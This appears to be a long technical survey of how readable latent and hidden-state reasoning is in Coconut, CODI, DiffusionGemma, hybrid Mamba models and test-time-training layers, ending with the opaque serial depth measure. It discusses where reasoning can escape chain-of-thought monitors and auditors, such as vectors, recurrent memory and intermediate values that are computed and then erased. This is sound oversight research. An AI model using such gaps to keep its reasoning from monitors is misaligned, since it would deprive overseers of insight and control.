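They decoded each vector by vocabulary projection. This is less risky here than in the middle of a looped block because the vector is the model's last hidden state, which the output step is designed to take as input.

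In the crossword problem, the GPT-2 Coconut model gave the right answer, and its vectors follow the written solution closely. The numbers 3 and 10 rank second and third in the first vector, and 30 ranks first in the second. The numbers 5 and 8 are near the top in the fourth vector, as is 40 in the fifth. In the sixth, 30 reappears in second place, presumably for the addition, and 70 ranks first in the state computed from that vector.

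To look for such patterns at scale, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search that works backwards from a known solution. For 70, it looks for 30 and 40 among the ten highest-ranked tokens at earlier positions, then for 10 and 3 before the 30, and for 5 and 8 before the 40. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, it found the dataset's own solution for 54% of the correct answers, and some valid solution for 65%. The figure rose to 93% when the search also treated numbers from the question as available, whether or not they appeared in a vector.

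The other three models mostly store results, not the numbers used to compute them. The search succeeded for 65–71% of their correct answers under the looser rule, but only 8–17% under the stricter one. The looser rule seems reasonable, since a model can look up the 10 and the 3 in the question when it needs them. But it makes the test easier, especially for short problems. For a one-step problem, the search only has to find the correct answer.

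As a control, they searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They found the best of five such solutions in only 2–8% of cases, so the lists of ten tokens clearly don't match just any solution. But a random solution usually has a different final answer and may fail for that reason alone. Wrong solutions that reach the right answer would have been a harder control.

The steps are harder to find in longer problems. For the GPT-2 Coconut model, the success rate dropped from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones. Some failures come from the search. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic 36 and Rani 46. The known solution first adds 36 and 40 to get 76, but the model seems to have added all three numbers at once, so 76 never appeared.

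Decoding can also explain mistakes. One problem asks how much money Bailey started with if she receives \$5 a week for eight weeks and ends up with \$100. The vectors contain the correct allowance total, 40, but 140 ranks above the correct answer, 60. The model apparently added the allowance to the final sum instead of subtracting it. When the model answered wrongly, the search found a valid solution in 24–36% of cases, each time with a wrong one encoded more strongly.

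The vectors probably contain more than the numbers decoded from them, and the model may use that extra information. In the original CODI experiments, Shen and colleagues found the expected intermediate results among the top five tokens for 97.1% of correct answers with one such result, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. They then trained a fresh GPT-2 to write out only the kind of numbers they could decode. It solved 34.0% of the problems, or 35.7% when it also wrote the operators, while CODI solved 43.7%. CODI also trains on full equations, so part of the gap may come from better training rather than from extra information in the vectors.

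### Checking a decoded step

The backward search needs a correct solution to look for, which is usually unavailable when someone wants to know why a model gave an answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method doesn't need one. It takes the highest-ranked whole number in each vector as the result of a step and lists the sums, differences, products and quotients that could have produced it. Then it changes numbers in the question to see which formula makes the right predictions.

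In their example, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the task is to find that total. The third vector of the Llama CODI model shows 17, which could be $22 - 5$ or, less sensibly, $5 + 22 - 10$. When 22 becomes 23, both formulas give 18, and the vector shows 18. When 5 becomes 6, the first formula gives 16 and the second gives 18, and the vector shows 16. When 10 becomes 20, the first formula still gives 17 and the second gives 7, and the vector shows 17. The subtraction therefore matches the vector after all three changes, and the other formula matches after only one.

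A solution counts as verified if every step in it passes. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied this to 460 problems in which every number is distinct and fits into one token. For the GPT-2 Coconut model, they could verify a solution for 93% of correct answers if one pass out of three was enough, 84% if they required two, and 67% if they required all three. The 93% relies on a weak standard, which the wrong formula in the medal problem would also have met.

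The rate was up to 62 points lower for wrong answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model may skip steps in those cases and then miscalculate. A failed check could therefore be a sign that an answer is unreliable, even if nobody knows the right answer.

Coconut's rates were up to 49 points lower on Llama than on GPT-2, while CODI's changed by no more than 8 points. This doesn't establish that Coconut's vectors become harder to read as models grow, because two base models are too few to show a trend. The Llama Coconut model also relied on its vectors least. It needed 22.5% of them to settle its arithmetic answers, and replacing them with average vectors lowered its score by only 5.8 points. It may do more of its computation outside the vectors.

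Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the models use the decoded steps. Changing the question shows that a vector's content depends on the question in the expected way, but not that the answer depends on that content. They also accept that the vectors may resemble written solutions because both methods train on them, and that a model that learned latent reasoning during its original training might be much less readable. The models are also tiny by current standards. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which intervenes on both methods, uses base models of up to four billion parameters.

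Other groups have found some causal evidence. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (December 2025), Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a Llama CODI model on three-step problems. The model stored the two intermediate results in the third and fifth of its six vectors, the same positions where 17 and 39 appear in the medal problem. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Cywinski and colleagues used activation patching to confirm that the model needs these results. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* also reports causal tests, in which the early vectors mattered most. This suggests that the vectors carry information forward, though the result is unsurprising because every later vector is computed from the earlier ones.

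Even in CODI, decoding the vectors doesn't always recover every reasoning step. Liang and Pan (2026), whose results Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise, used a task in which each problem has only one valid chain of intermediate values. They found all the values when the chain was shorter than three steps. In longer chains the middle values were missing, and the model computed the last step only when it produced the answer. An auditor who decoded the vectors couldn't easily tell whether the model had skipped the missing steps or stored them in another form.

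### One line of reasoning or several

A decoded solution would be more seriously incomplete if a vector held several lines of reasoning at once, as Hao and colleagues claim happens in Coconut. A written step commits the model to one option, but a vector could keep several open, which is called *superposition*. The model could then explore all branches of a puzzle side by side and drop the bad ones later, as in breadth-first search.

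The evidence comes from ProsQA. In one puzzle about Alex, when the model was made to switch to text after one vector, it gave the category "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33, with the rest spread over other options. When it switched after two vectors, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which belongs to a different branch. The first vector therefore had not locked the model into the option it ranked highest at that point.

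Dilgren and Wiegreffe reply that Coconut's training includes many examples in which written steps follow a few vectors, so it is unsurprising that the model can continue that way. If Hao and colleagues had asked for the answer instead, the model would have given it without any vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that the option that dominates the early vectors is the model's final answer, so the narrowing from one vector to the next looks more like growing confidence in a conclusion the model had already reached than like a search.

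Spread-out probabilities are weak evidence for superposition, since every language model produces them. To show a parallel search, researchers would have to find that the model develops several branches over successive vectors, and that removing one makes its answer worse.

*The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* likewise finds no superposition in Coconut, which reached 96.6% accuracy in the paper's tests without any vectors. The paper also examines Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training and feeds an ordinary model a weighted mixture of token vectors. The models reduced the mixture to a single interpretation within the first few layers.

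Superposition seems possible with different training. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (2025) worked out how a Coconut model could search in parallel, and trained a two-layer model from scratch whose vectors fit the theory. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) confirmed that models trained from scratch for latent reasoning search ProsQA in parallel, while models that start from ordinary language models do not. Starting from an ordinary language model is closer to what a company would do today, but the result also means that future latent reasoning models need not have the readable vectors that current ones have.

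### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly, so vectors pass from one draft to the next instead of from one token to the next. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*. The model starts with 256 random tokens. In each round it may change any of them, and every position can attend to both earlier and later positions. It usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, once its predictions are confident and no longer changing.

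Two things pass from one round to the next, the current tokens and one vector per position:

$$S = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat{\ell})\,W_E$$

where $\hat{\ell}$ are the scores for the possible tokens and $W_E$ is the table of token vectors. If the model gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%, the vector is 0.7 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.3 times the one for "dog". This design keeps the vectors close to the vocabulary, which Coconut's do not have to be.

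Engels and colleagues tested how much of this mixture the model needs. They kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and made the rest uninformative. Scores on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks did not fall. They then classified the surviving tokens on 800 user prompts. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% matched or resembled the final token at the same position or a nearby one. Most of what the model passes on is therefore a set of guesses about its own text, which a monitor could read. Removing the other tokens is a stronger test than finding familiar words in a vector, because it shows that the model can do without them, at least on average.

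A reader of the final text can still miss part of the reasoning. Engels and colleagues asked the model for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told it to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In some runs the model first wrote the 3, used it to compute the following terms, and only then replaced it, so the 3 doesn't appear in the final answer.

In DiffusionGemma, the order of the text also doesn't show what caused what. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning second. After four rounds, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three, it filled in the reasoning further down and corrected the answer to 8. Reasoning that appears after an answer can therefore have produced it, which is impossible in an ordinary model. Reasoning that appears before an answer may also have been filled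 in after the answer was settled. Only a record of the drafts would show which came first.

In the same example, the model briefly held two versions of the sentence, one with a one-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer that shifted all the later words by one position. So a model trained on mixtures of token vectors can hold alternatives at the same time, but Engels and colleagues found this only for spacing, not for two different arguments.

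Engels and colleagues also compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4, the ordinary model it is based on, on tests in which a monitor reads a model's output and tries to infer what influenced its behaviour. The two were about equally easy to monitor, although DiffusionGemma wrote less. But its answers in these tests ran over many blocks, which it produces in order like an ordinary model, so it is still unknown how well a monitor would do when all the reasoning happens within one block. They warn that larger blocks, different training or heavy reinforcement learning could make the vectors much harder to read.

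### A vector behind every token

Coconut confines its vectors to a short stretch between the question and the answer. The Full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues (August 2026) passes vectors through the whole text. In Raschka's account, this design blends each new token's vector with the last hidden state. The model still writes readable reasoning, but each pass also receives information that never became a token.

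This could be harder to notice than the missing text in Coconut, where a monitor sees only six vectors, because the written reasoning here may look complete. The experiments in which this design shortened the written reasoning at equal accuracy suggest that the vectors carried some of the reasoning, though the model may also have learned to write fewer unnecessary words. To find out, researchers could adapt the DiffusionGemma test by reducing each hidden state to its few most likely tokens before it enters the next pass. If accuracy held, the text and those tokens would contain most of the information the model needs. If accuracy fell, some of the reasoning would be in a form that vocabulary projection doesn't capture.

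## Models that mix attention with recurrent memory

Hybrid architectures, which combine attention and recurrent layers, also carry information along the whole text in a form that nobody can read. Unlike the Full-bandwidth transformer, they are already widely used. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the attention layers do most of the exact lookup, while the recurrent memory has more influence on the language and style of the answer. But researchers can sometimes find two quite different sets of components behind the same behaviour, which weakens the claim that either set explains it.

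### A memory of fixed size

Replacing most attention layers with recurrent ones saves time as well as memory on long inputs. Lieber and colleagues report that Jamba processed about three times as many tokens per second as Mixtral on inputs of 128,000 tokens.

At each token, a recurrent layer updates its fixed-size memory $h$ and reads from it:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

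Here $x_t$ is the layer's input and $y_t$ is its output. $A_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, $B_t$ sets how strongly the new token is written, and $C_t$ sets what the layer reads out. In Mamba, the kind of recurrent layer in Jamba, all three depend on the input, so what the memory keeps depends on the text.

Substituting the first equation into itself, starting from an empty memory, shows how much each earlier token counts:

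$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} C_t \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} A_k\right) B_j\, x_j$$

The factor in front of $x_j$ is the weight of token $j$. If $A = 0.5$ and $B = C = 1$ at every step, the current token has weight 1, the one before it 0.5, and a token three steps back $0.5^3 = 0.125$. If $A$ is 0 at just one step, every product that includes this step is 0, and the layer has lost everything before it. (In Mamba, $A$ never quite reaches 0, but it can come very close.)

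Actual memories are tables of numbers. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, describe the memory of Mamba-2, a later version, as a store in which each token writes a value under a key. Suppose the key for Alice is $(1, 0)$ and the key for Bob is $(0, 1)$. The layer can store "garden" under the first and "kitchen" under the second, and the query $(1, 0)$ then returns only "garden". But keys of two numbers leave no room for a third person. Carol's key would overlap with at least one of the others, and a query for Carol would return a mixture. This is one reason why recurrent layers struggle with exact retrieval from long texts. (Because each memory state builds on the previous one, recurrence can also lengthen the chain of computation that never appears as text.)

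### What attention maps leave out

Attention weights are a popular first explanation because they show which earlier tokens a layer drew on. Only 4 of Jamba's 32 layers use attention, so the weights cover one in eight of the layers that move information between tokens. Those four layers are evidently important, because Jamba could still find a single statement inserted in a text of up to 256,000 tokens.

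The maps also don't show what the attended token contained. Suppose a contract defines "the Supplier" on page 1, and an attention head strongly attends to the word "Supplier" on page 40. Earlier recurrent layers may have added the definition to the hidden state of that later word, so the map points to page 40 even though the information came from page 1. This can also happen in an ordinary transformer, but there researchers can combine the maps of all the layers to trace the information further back. They can't do this in Jamba, because 28 of its 32 layers have no attention map.

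Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, treat the weights in the unrolled sum as attention weights, which gives substitute attention maps for every recurrent layer. These weights can be negative and don't have to add up to one. Mamba also has about a thousand times as many maps as a transformer, because it processes each channel (one coordinate of the layer's vectors) separately. To get one score per token, Ali and colleagues average the maps over the channels in each layer and multiply the averages across layers. They report that the resulting explanations scored about as well as those for transformers of similar size, though they developed the method mainly on image classifiers. Averaging can hide large weights of opposite sign. If one channel passes a token on with weight 0.8 and another with −0.8, the average is zero.

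Each input to the recurrent step also mixes several tokens. A Mamba layer first blends each token with a few preceding ones and applies a nonlinear function called SiLU, so the result can't be divided exactly among the tokens. For example, SiLU(2) is 1.76, but SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, apply SiLU to each token's contribution to the blend separately, which gave a smaller error than the other approximations they tried.

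Pitorro and Treviso tested the method on a copying task, where the correct source token for each output token is known. On Mamba-2, it reached an average precision of 0.86 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.49 for the hidden-attention maps. On Mamba-1, the best variant reached 0.47, compared with 0.36. They also trained models without the SiLU step, which made the division exact, and these models performed about as well. Developers could therefore make recurrent layers easier to explain with little loss of performance, at least in small models.

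### Transformer methods applied to Mamba

Several other methods work on Mamba with some adaptation. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) cites one study that located stored facts in Mamba's middle layers and another that adapted a well-known analysis of how a model identifies who receives something in a sentence. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that researchers have also applied the tuned lens, a trained variant of vocabulary projection, and steered Mamba by adding vectors to its hidden states.

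These methods would carry over more easily if Mamba represented the same concepts as a transformer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained sparse autoencoders on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and on Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same data. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 when they matched Pythia with a second Pythia model trained from a different random start, so the change of architecture made little difference. Mamba's average may have been raised a little because it has twice as many layers, and therefore twice as many candidate features. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a suffix or a punctuation mark.

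*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports near-complete alignment between Mamba and Pythia, but acknowledges that its larger dictionary for Pythia (32,768 features, compared with 12,288 for Mamba) may have inflated the result.

Models with similar features can use different mechanisms. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba often doesn't write information about a token into its memory until it processes the next token. Someone who patched the memory only at the token's own position could wrongly conclude that the memory never stored the information.

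### Which layers retrieve and which set the manner

In a hybrid, researchers also have to find out whether the attention layers or the recurrent layers produced a given behavior. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let a model read a context, then deleted either the stored keys and values or the recurrent memory before the model read the question (*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*). The context contained a small dictionary, a list, an instruction to answer only in a certain language, or a description of a persona such as a pirate. The table gives the scores for two of the models.

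| | Qwen3.5-4B: both | attention only | recurrence only | Falcon-H1-7B: both | attention only | recurrence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a dictionary value | 100% | 89% | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Name a list item by position | 100% | 98% | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Answer in the requested language | 97% | 1% | 70% | 92% | 5% | 61% |
| Adopt the persona | 69% | 14% | 49% | 75% | 29% | 25% |

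The pattern for lookup and language held in all nine models tested, although the language gap was small in the largest Falcon model (41% with recurrence only, 25% with attention only). The two larger Falcon models did slightly better on the persona with attention only.

Deleting half of a model's memory puts it into a state that it never normally reaches, so some of these failures might come from the disruption. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the keys and values from one context with the recurrent memory from a second. When the two contexts stored different dictionary values and requested different languages, the models usually gave the dictionary value from the first context in the language requested by the second. This happened in at least 99% of cases in the smaller Falcon model, all cases in Qwen3.5-4B, and about 72% of cases in the largest Falcon model.

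A model can therefore report an instruction it isn't following. Qwen3.5-9B, with only its attention memory, correctly named the requested language in English 90% of the time, but gave the name in that language only 5% of the time. An auditor who finds that the attention layers have access to an instruction hasn't shown that the instruction influenced the answer.

The recurrent memory does hold some information about individual words. Afendulev and colleagues showed the models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether "sleep" was on the list. When it could use only recurrence, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly said yes 87% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated words. The model seems to have kept the list's topic but not its exact words.

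Experiments like these can also go wrong without warning. Most public software for hybrid models ignores a restored recurrent memory if the question is fed in as several tokens at once. The model then behaves as if it had no context, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the recurrent memory is useless. Afendulev and colleagues found this error in one of their set-ups and now check that the restored memory changes the output before recording results.

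The division is less clear on realistic questions. Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on documents averaging 84,000 tokens. It answered 30.2% of the questions correctly with both kinds of memory, 20.2% when only attention could reach the document, and 5.1% when only recurrence could, though it may have been able to answer some of that 5.1% without the document. With attention only, it kept 63% of its accuracy on questions whose answer appears word for word in the text, but 46% on the others. Recurrence seems to matter more when the model has to infer the answer or combine several passages.

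This balance depends on training. After ordinary training on such questions, accuracy rose to 34.6% with both memories and 25.0% with attention only, but stayed at 5.0% with recurrence only. Lee and colleagues then added a training objective that temporarily blocked attention to the document, which forced the model to use its recurrent memory. This improved accuracy by another 3.9 percentage points on average. An account of what each layer does may therefore be wrong after fine-tuning.

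### Following one retrieval through a hybrid

Kale and colleagues traced how a model answers a question that takes two steps. In the prompt, the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, so to locate the ball the model first has to identify "Alice" and then look up her location. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token of this prompt into a second story, where Alice is in the garden, and let the model finish. If the copied state already contained the answer, "office" should become more likely. If it contained only "Alice", the model should look up her location in the new story and favour "garden". If it contained the position of the fact in the list, the model should favour "kitchen", which is at that position in the second story.

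In two hybrids, Nemotron-H and Granite-H, the copied state mainly favoured "garden" up to the last attention layer. After that layer, it favoured "office", because the attention layer had used the name to find the location. In Nemotron-H, attention layers accounted for 95% of this conversion from name to location, although they make up only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens. Eight attention heads reproduced almost the whole effect in Nemotron-H, while the best eight in Granite-H reproduced 69–75%.

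Recurrent layers helped carry the name to the attention layer. When Kale and colleagues replaced the outputs of certain recurrent layers with those from a prompt about Bob, the model partly switched to looking up Bob. So an attention map might correctly show that the model read the sentence about Alice, but it would not show why the model looked her up.

The lookup sometimes continued after the last attention layer. Kale and colleagues replaced the memory of the remaining recurrent layers with memory from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this shifted the odds towards Alice's location in that story, by a factor of 2.7 in Nemotron-H and by less in the other three. Swapping two locations that the question didn't ask about had almost no effect in Nemotron-H, so its recurrent layers evidently used the relevant fact.

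These results don't necessarily contradict the zeros in the table. Afendulev and colleagues counted only exact answers, and in Kale and colleagues' experiment the odds shifted but the top answer usually stayed the same. It changed more often only when they skipped the last attention layer's contribution. Nemotron-H also showed no such reading when the locations were room numbers. The recurrent memory can probably support a lookup that it couldn't do alone.

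Researchers can't tell from a model's design whether it uses this second route, so they would have to test each model separately. NVIDIA made Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 by shrinking a 12-billion-parameter model, and only the smaller of the two uses the route.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Jiang and Zhang studied how Mamba-2 responds to boundary tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text. Each head in a Mamba-2 layer has a gate that determines how strongly a token overwrites the head's memory. In many heads, this gate opens unusually wide at boundary tokens. In a model with 2.7 billion parameters, Jiang and Zhang listed the 254 heads whose gates specialised in the start marker. A second list of 254 heads, chosen by strength of activation alone, shared only 13 heads with the first.

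They then silenced each set and measured how much worse the model predicted the eight tokens after the marker. Silencing the first set raised the error by 1.70 nats more than silencing a random set of the same size, and silencing the second raised it by 2.40 more. (An increase of one nat divides the probability the model gives the correct token by about 2.7.) A researcher who had only one of these sets might have presented it as the circuit for this behaviour.

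The 13 shared heads could have caused both effects, so Jiang and Zhang also silenced each list's other 241 heads separately. For predicting line breaks, both groups mattered, with increases of 6.58 and 1.68 nats. But in the other three combinations of model size and task, only one of the two groups did more damage than random heads. The evidence for two separate sets that both matter is therefore weaker than the main result suggests. Still, the tests show that at least one list missed important heads in every case.

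The gate's response to the input, which led Jiang and Zhang to these heads, also explained little of their importance. Changing that response raised the error by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the heads' outputs raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. They didn't find the same problem in Mamba-1, where each channel has its own gate, or in the Pythia transformers. They suspect that sharing one gate among many channels spreads the computation over overlapping groups of heads.

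They did not test hybrids, but Kale and colleagues saw something similar in one, Nemotron-H. They could partly redirect the lookup to Bob by replacing recurrent layers that appeared to contribute almost nothing, and this worked nearly as well as replacing the layers that contributed most. But the lookup of Alice weakened substantially only when they replaced the layers that contributed most. So which layers count as carrying the name depends on whether researchers test by adding a name or by removing one.

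Silencing a set of heads can show that the output depends on them, but not that it depends on them alone. To claim that a circuit fully explains an output, researchers would also have to show that the output stays the same when they replace everything outside the circuit with neutral values. Without that test, the circuit is a partial explanation, and an auditor who monitors only those heads may miss a change elsewhere. As an easy first check, Jiang and Zhang suggest finding a second set of heads by a different method and silencing the heads that the two sets don't share.

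### When the weights change during reading

In all these experiments, the model's weights stay the same while its memory changes. In *test-time training*, the memory is itself a small network, and the model updates that network's weights as it processes the input. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) calls these *fast weights*. The *slow weights*, which developers train in advance, stay fixed during use.

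*Select-TTT* (2026) gives the basic update. For each token, the layer computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and it adjusts the fast weights $W$ so that the small network $f_W$ better predicts the value from the key:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\, \nabla_W \mathcal{L}\big(f_{W_{i-1}}(k_i),\, v_i\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error and $\eta$ the step size. In the simplest case, the network multiplies the key by a single number $W$ and the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(Wk - v)^2$. The update then becomes

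$$W_i = (1 - \eta k_i^2)\, W_{i-1} + \eta k_i v_i$$

With $\eta = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, each token halves the old weight and adds half of the new value. This is the earlier recurrent update with $A = B = 0.5$, so the difference between memory and weights is partly in how we describe the model. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) likewise treats the recurrent state as the parameter that the model adapts.

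For a simple network like this one, researchers could calculate the weight of each earlier token, as in hidden attention. If the small network has several layers with nonlinear functions between them, each update depends on the earlier ones in a more complicated way, and the memory is no longer a sum of what each token wrote. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) lets all the layers write to one shared set of fast weights. To explain what a layer reads from these weights, researchers would also need to know which other layers had changed them.

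An explanation of such a model has to specify which weights it describes. The published file contains the slow weights and the starting values of the fast weights. By the thousandth token, the fast weights have changed, and a different text would have changed them differently. A circuit found after the model reads one document may not exist after it reads another, and a probe trained on the layer's early outputs may fail later in the same text. In an explanation, "the model" would therefore have to mean the slow weights, the update rule and everything the model has read so far. An auditor with all three could in principle rebuild the fast weights at any point. If a product kept the fast weights from one conversation to the next, the auditor would also need the earlier conversations.

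The published work on these layers seems to focus on their design. No interpretability study of their fast weights has been found, although *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) traces the idea of fast weights to the 1980s. The closest existing methods may be those for studying ordinary training. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers compare saved versions of a model to see when a mechanism forms or disappears. Researchers could make the same comparison within a single text by saving the fast weights before and after a passage, but they would need a new set of saved versions for every text, rather than one set per model as in ordinary training.

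## How much reasoning can go unwritten

Fast weights, loops and latent reasoning all let a model do more computation before any of it appears as text. *Opaque serial depth* measures this as the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable step. In ordinary transformers it is in the thousands and grows slowly as the models get larger, while in a model that reasons in vectors it can reach the millions. It is a limit on what a model could work out without writing it down, but a poor guide to what the model actually works out.

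### Counting gates instead of layers

Counting a network's layers is ambiguous because it is unclear whether a rescaling step, for example, is a layer of its own. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore represents the network as a *circuit* of very simple operations, called gates. A gate can add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so operations that run side by side count only once. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. In general, a sum of $n$ numbers has a depth of $\log_2 n$, rounded up.

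Their example is a network that turns one number into another through two hidden layers of four neurons each. In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero, which takes two levels. In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (one level), adds them up (two levels) and replaces a negative result with zero (one level), for a total of four. The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them up, which takes three levels. The network's depth is $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$.

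Many circuits can compute the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest one. They limit the circuit's size because otherwise a huge table of every possible input and its answer would make any network look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, so researchers calculate the depth of one particular circuit and publish it as an upper bound.

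The opaque serial depth of a whole answer is defined by connecting the circuits of all the forward passes, marking some points as readable, and taking the greatest depth between readable points. In an ordinary transformer every token is readable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass on the longest text the model accepts. It has been calculated by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models.

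| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length matters even less. The bound for the smallest model is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ with $T$ tokens, so doubling the text length adds eight levels.

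Mixture-of-experts models are shallower by this measure because their experts run in parallel. When a router picks eight experts, summing their outputs adds only three levels, however many parameters the experts contain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program to calculate bounds. Its bounds are about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand. The program gave a bound of 4,096 for a plain mixture-of-experts design with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B.

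That comparison is uneven because the mixture has 28 layers and Gemma has 48, and because the calculation for the mixture used a text of 512 tokens instead of Gemma's maximum of 128,000. The shorter text makes little difference. Scaled down to 28 layers, Gemma's figure would be about 6,600, so the layer count accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap. Some of the rest probably comes from extra rescaling steps in Gemma's layers. The figures therefore show how much depth developers avoid by adding experts instead of layers, not that routing itself makes a network shallower.

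### Which steps count as readable

The result depends heavily on which points someone marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide, though they accept that both involve judgement. One is to check whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the contents of that point alone. The other is to look at the training, because the contents probably have their ordinary meaning if training taught the model to imitate human text at that point and put little pressure on it to do anything else there.

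Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second idea into a test that someone can apply before training, using only the design and the training plan. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In their test, a point is readable if it meets three conditions:

1. Pre-training taught the model to produce material there that people understand, such as text, code or images.
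2. The model can output only tokens whose meaning comes from that training, apart from a few with a fixed meaning, such as an end marker.
3. Developers have not modified the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

As an added safeguard, training must not pass gradients back through the point. Coconut fails the test because its vectors are not tokens. A model that reasons in newly invented tokens also fails, even though it produces one discrete symbol at a time.

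The test doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the text. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's written reasoning into gibberish, the text still counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues chose this because nobody can know before training how legible the reasoning will be. They also fear that a stricter rule would encourage developers to train models to write clean-looking English that hides more of the reasoning than it reveals. Low depth by this measure therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but not that a person could follow it.

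The two papers differ on whether mixtures of token vectors, which Soft Thinking feeds back into an ordinary model, are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count them as readable, because they consist of tokens and the model's training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such mixtures in pre-training. If a model feeds back 1,000 mixtures before it answers, its opaque depth is that of one pass under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition and 1,000 passes under Sheffield and colleagues'. Sheffield and colleagues also assign DiffusionGemma a high opaque depth because it passes vectors between drafts, although Engels and colleagues could interpret most of what those vectors contained.

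### A formula and a worked case

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of the hidden state, $S$ the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Almost all of it comes from long sums. Each layer adds up $d$ numbers three times in a row, when it computes queries and keys, when it combines the attention heads and when it enters the MLP. It then adds up the MLP's inner values, of which there are usually $4d$, and that costs $\log_2 d + 2$ levels. Comparing a query with a key takes a sum over about 128 numbers (7 levels), and collecting values from the text takes a sum over $S$ tokens. With 8 levels for everything else, the constants add up to $2 + 7 + 8 = 17$.

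For a model with 60 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the width and the text length are 13 and 17. Each layer therefore needs $4 \times 13 + 17 + 17 = 86$ levels, and the whole pass needs $60 \times 86 = 5{,}160$. Doubling the width would add 240 levels, and doubling the text length would add only 60.

If the developers loop 40 of the 60 layers four times, a token goes through $20 + 4 \times 40 = 180$ layer applications, and the depth triples to 15,480. If the original model instead feeds its last hidden state back 1,000 times before it writes anything, the depth is $1{,}000 \times 5{,}160$, or about 5.2 million.

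Depth has grown slowly under ordinary scaling. In open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Sheffield and colleagues combine this with the growth in training compute and project that depth will increase by about 22% a year. At that rate, ordinary models would take more than five years to match the tripling that looping produced in the example. No open model with written reasoning has a depth above 17,000. The figures for closed models are unknown. Redwood Research has called on companies to publish externally verified information about how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow, and proposes opaque serial depth as the measure.

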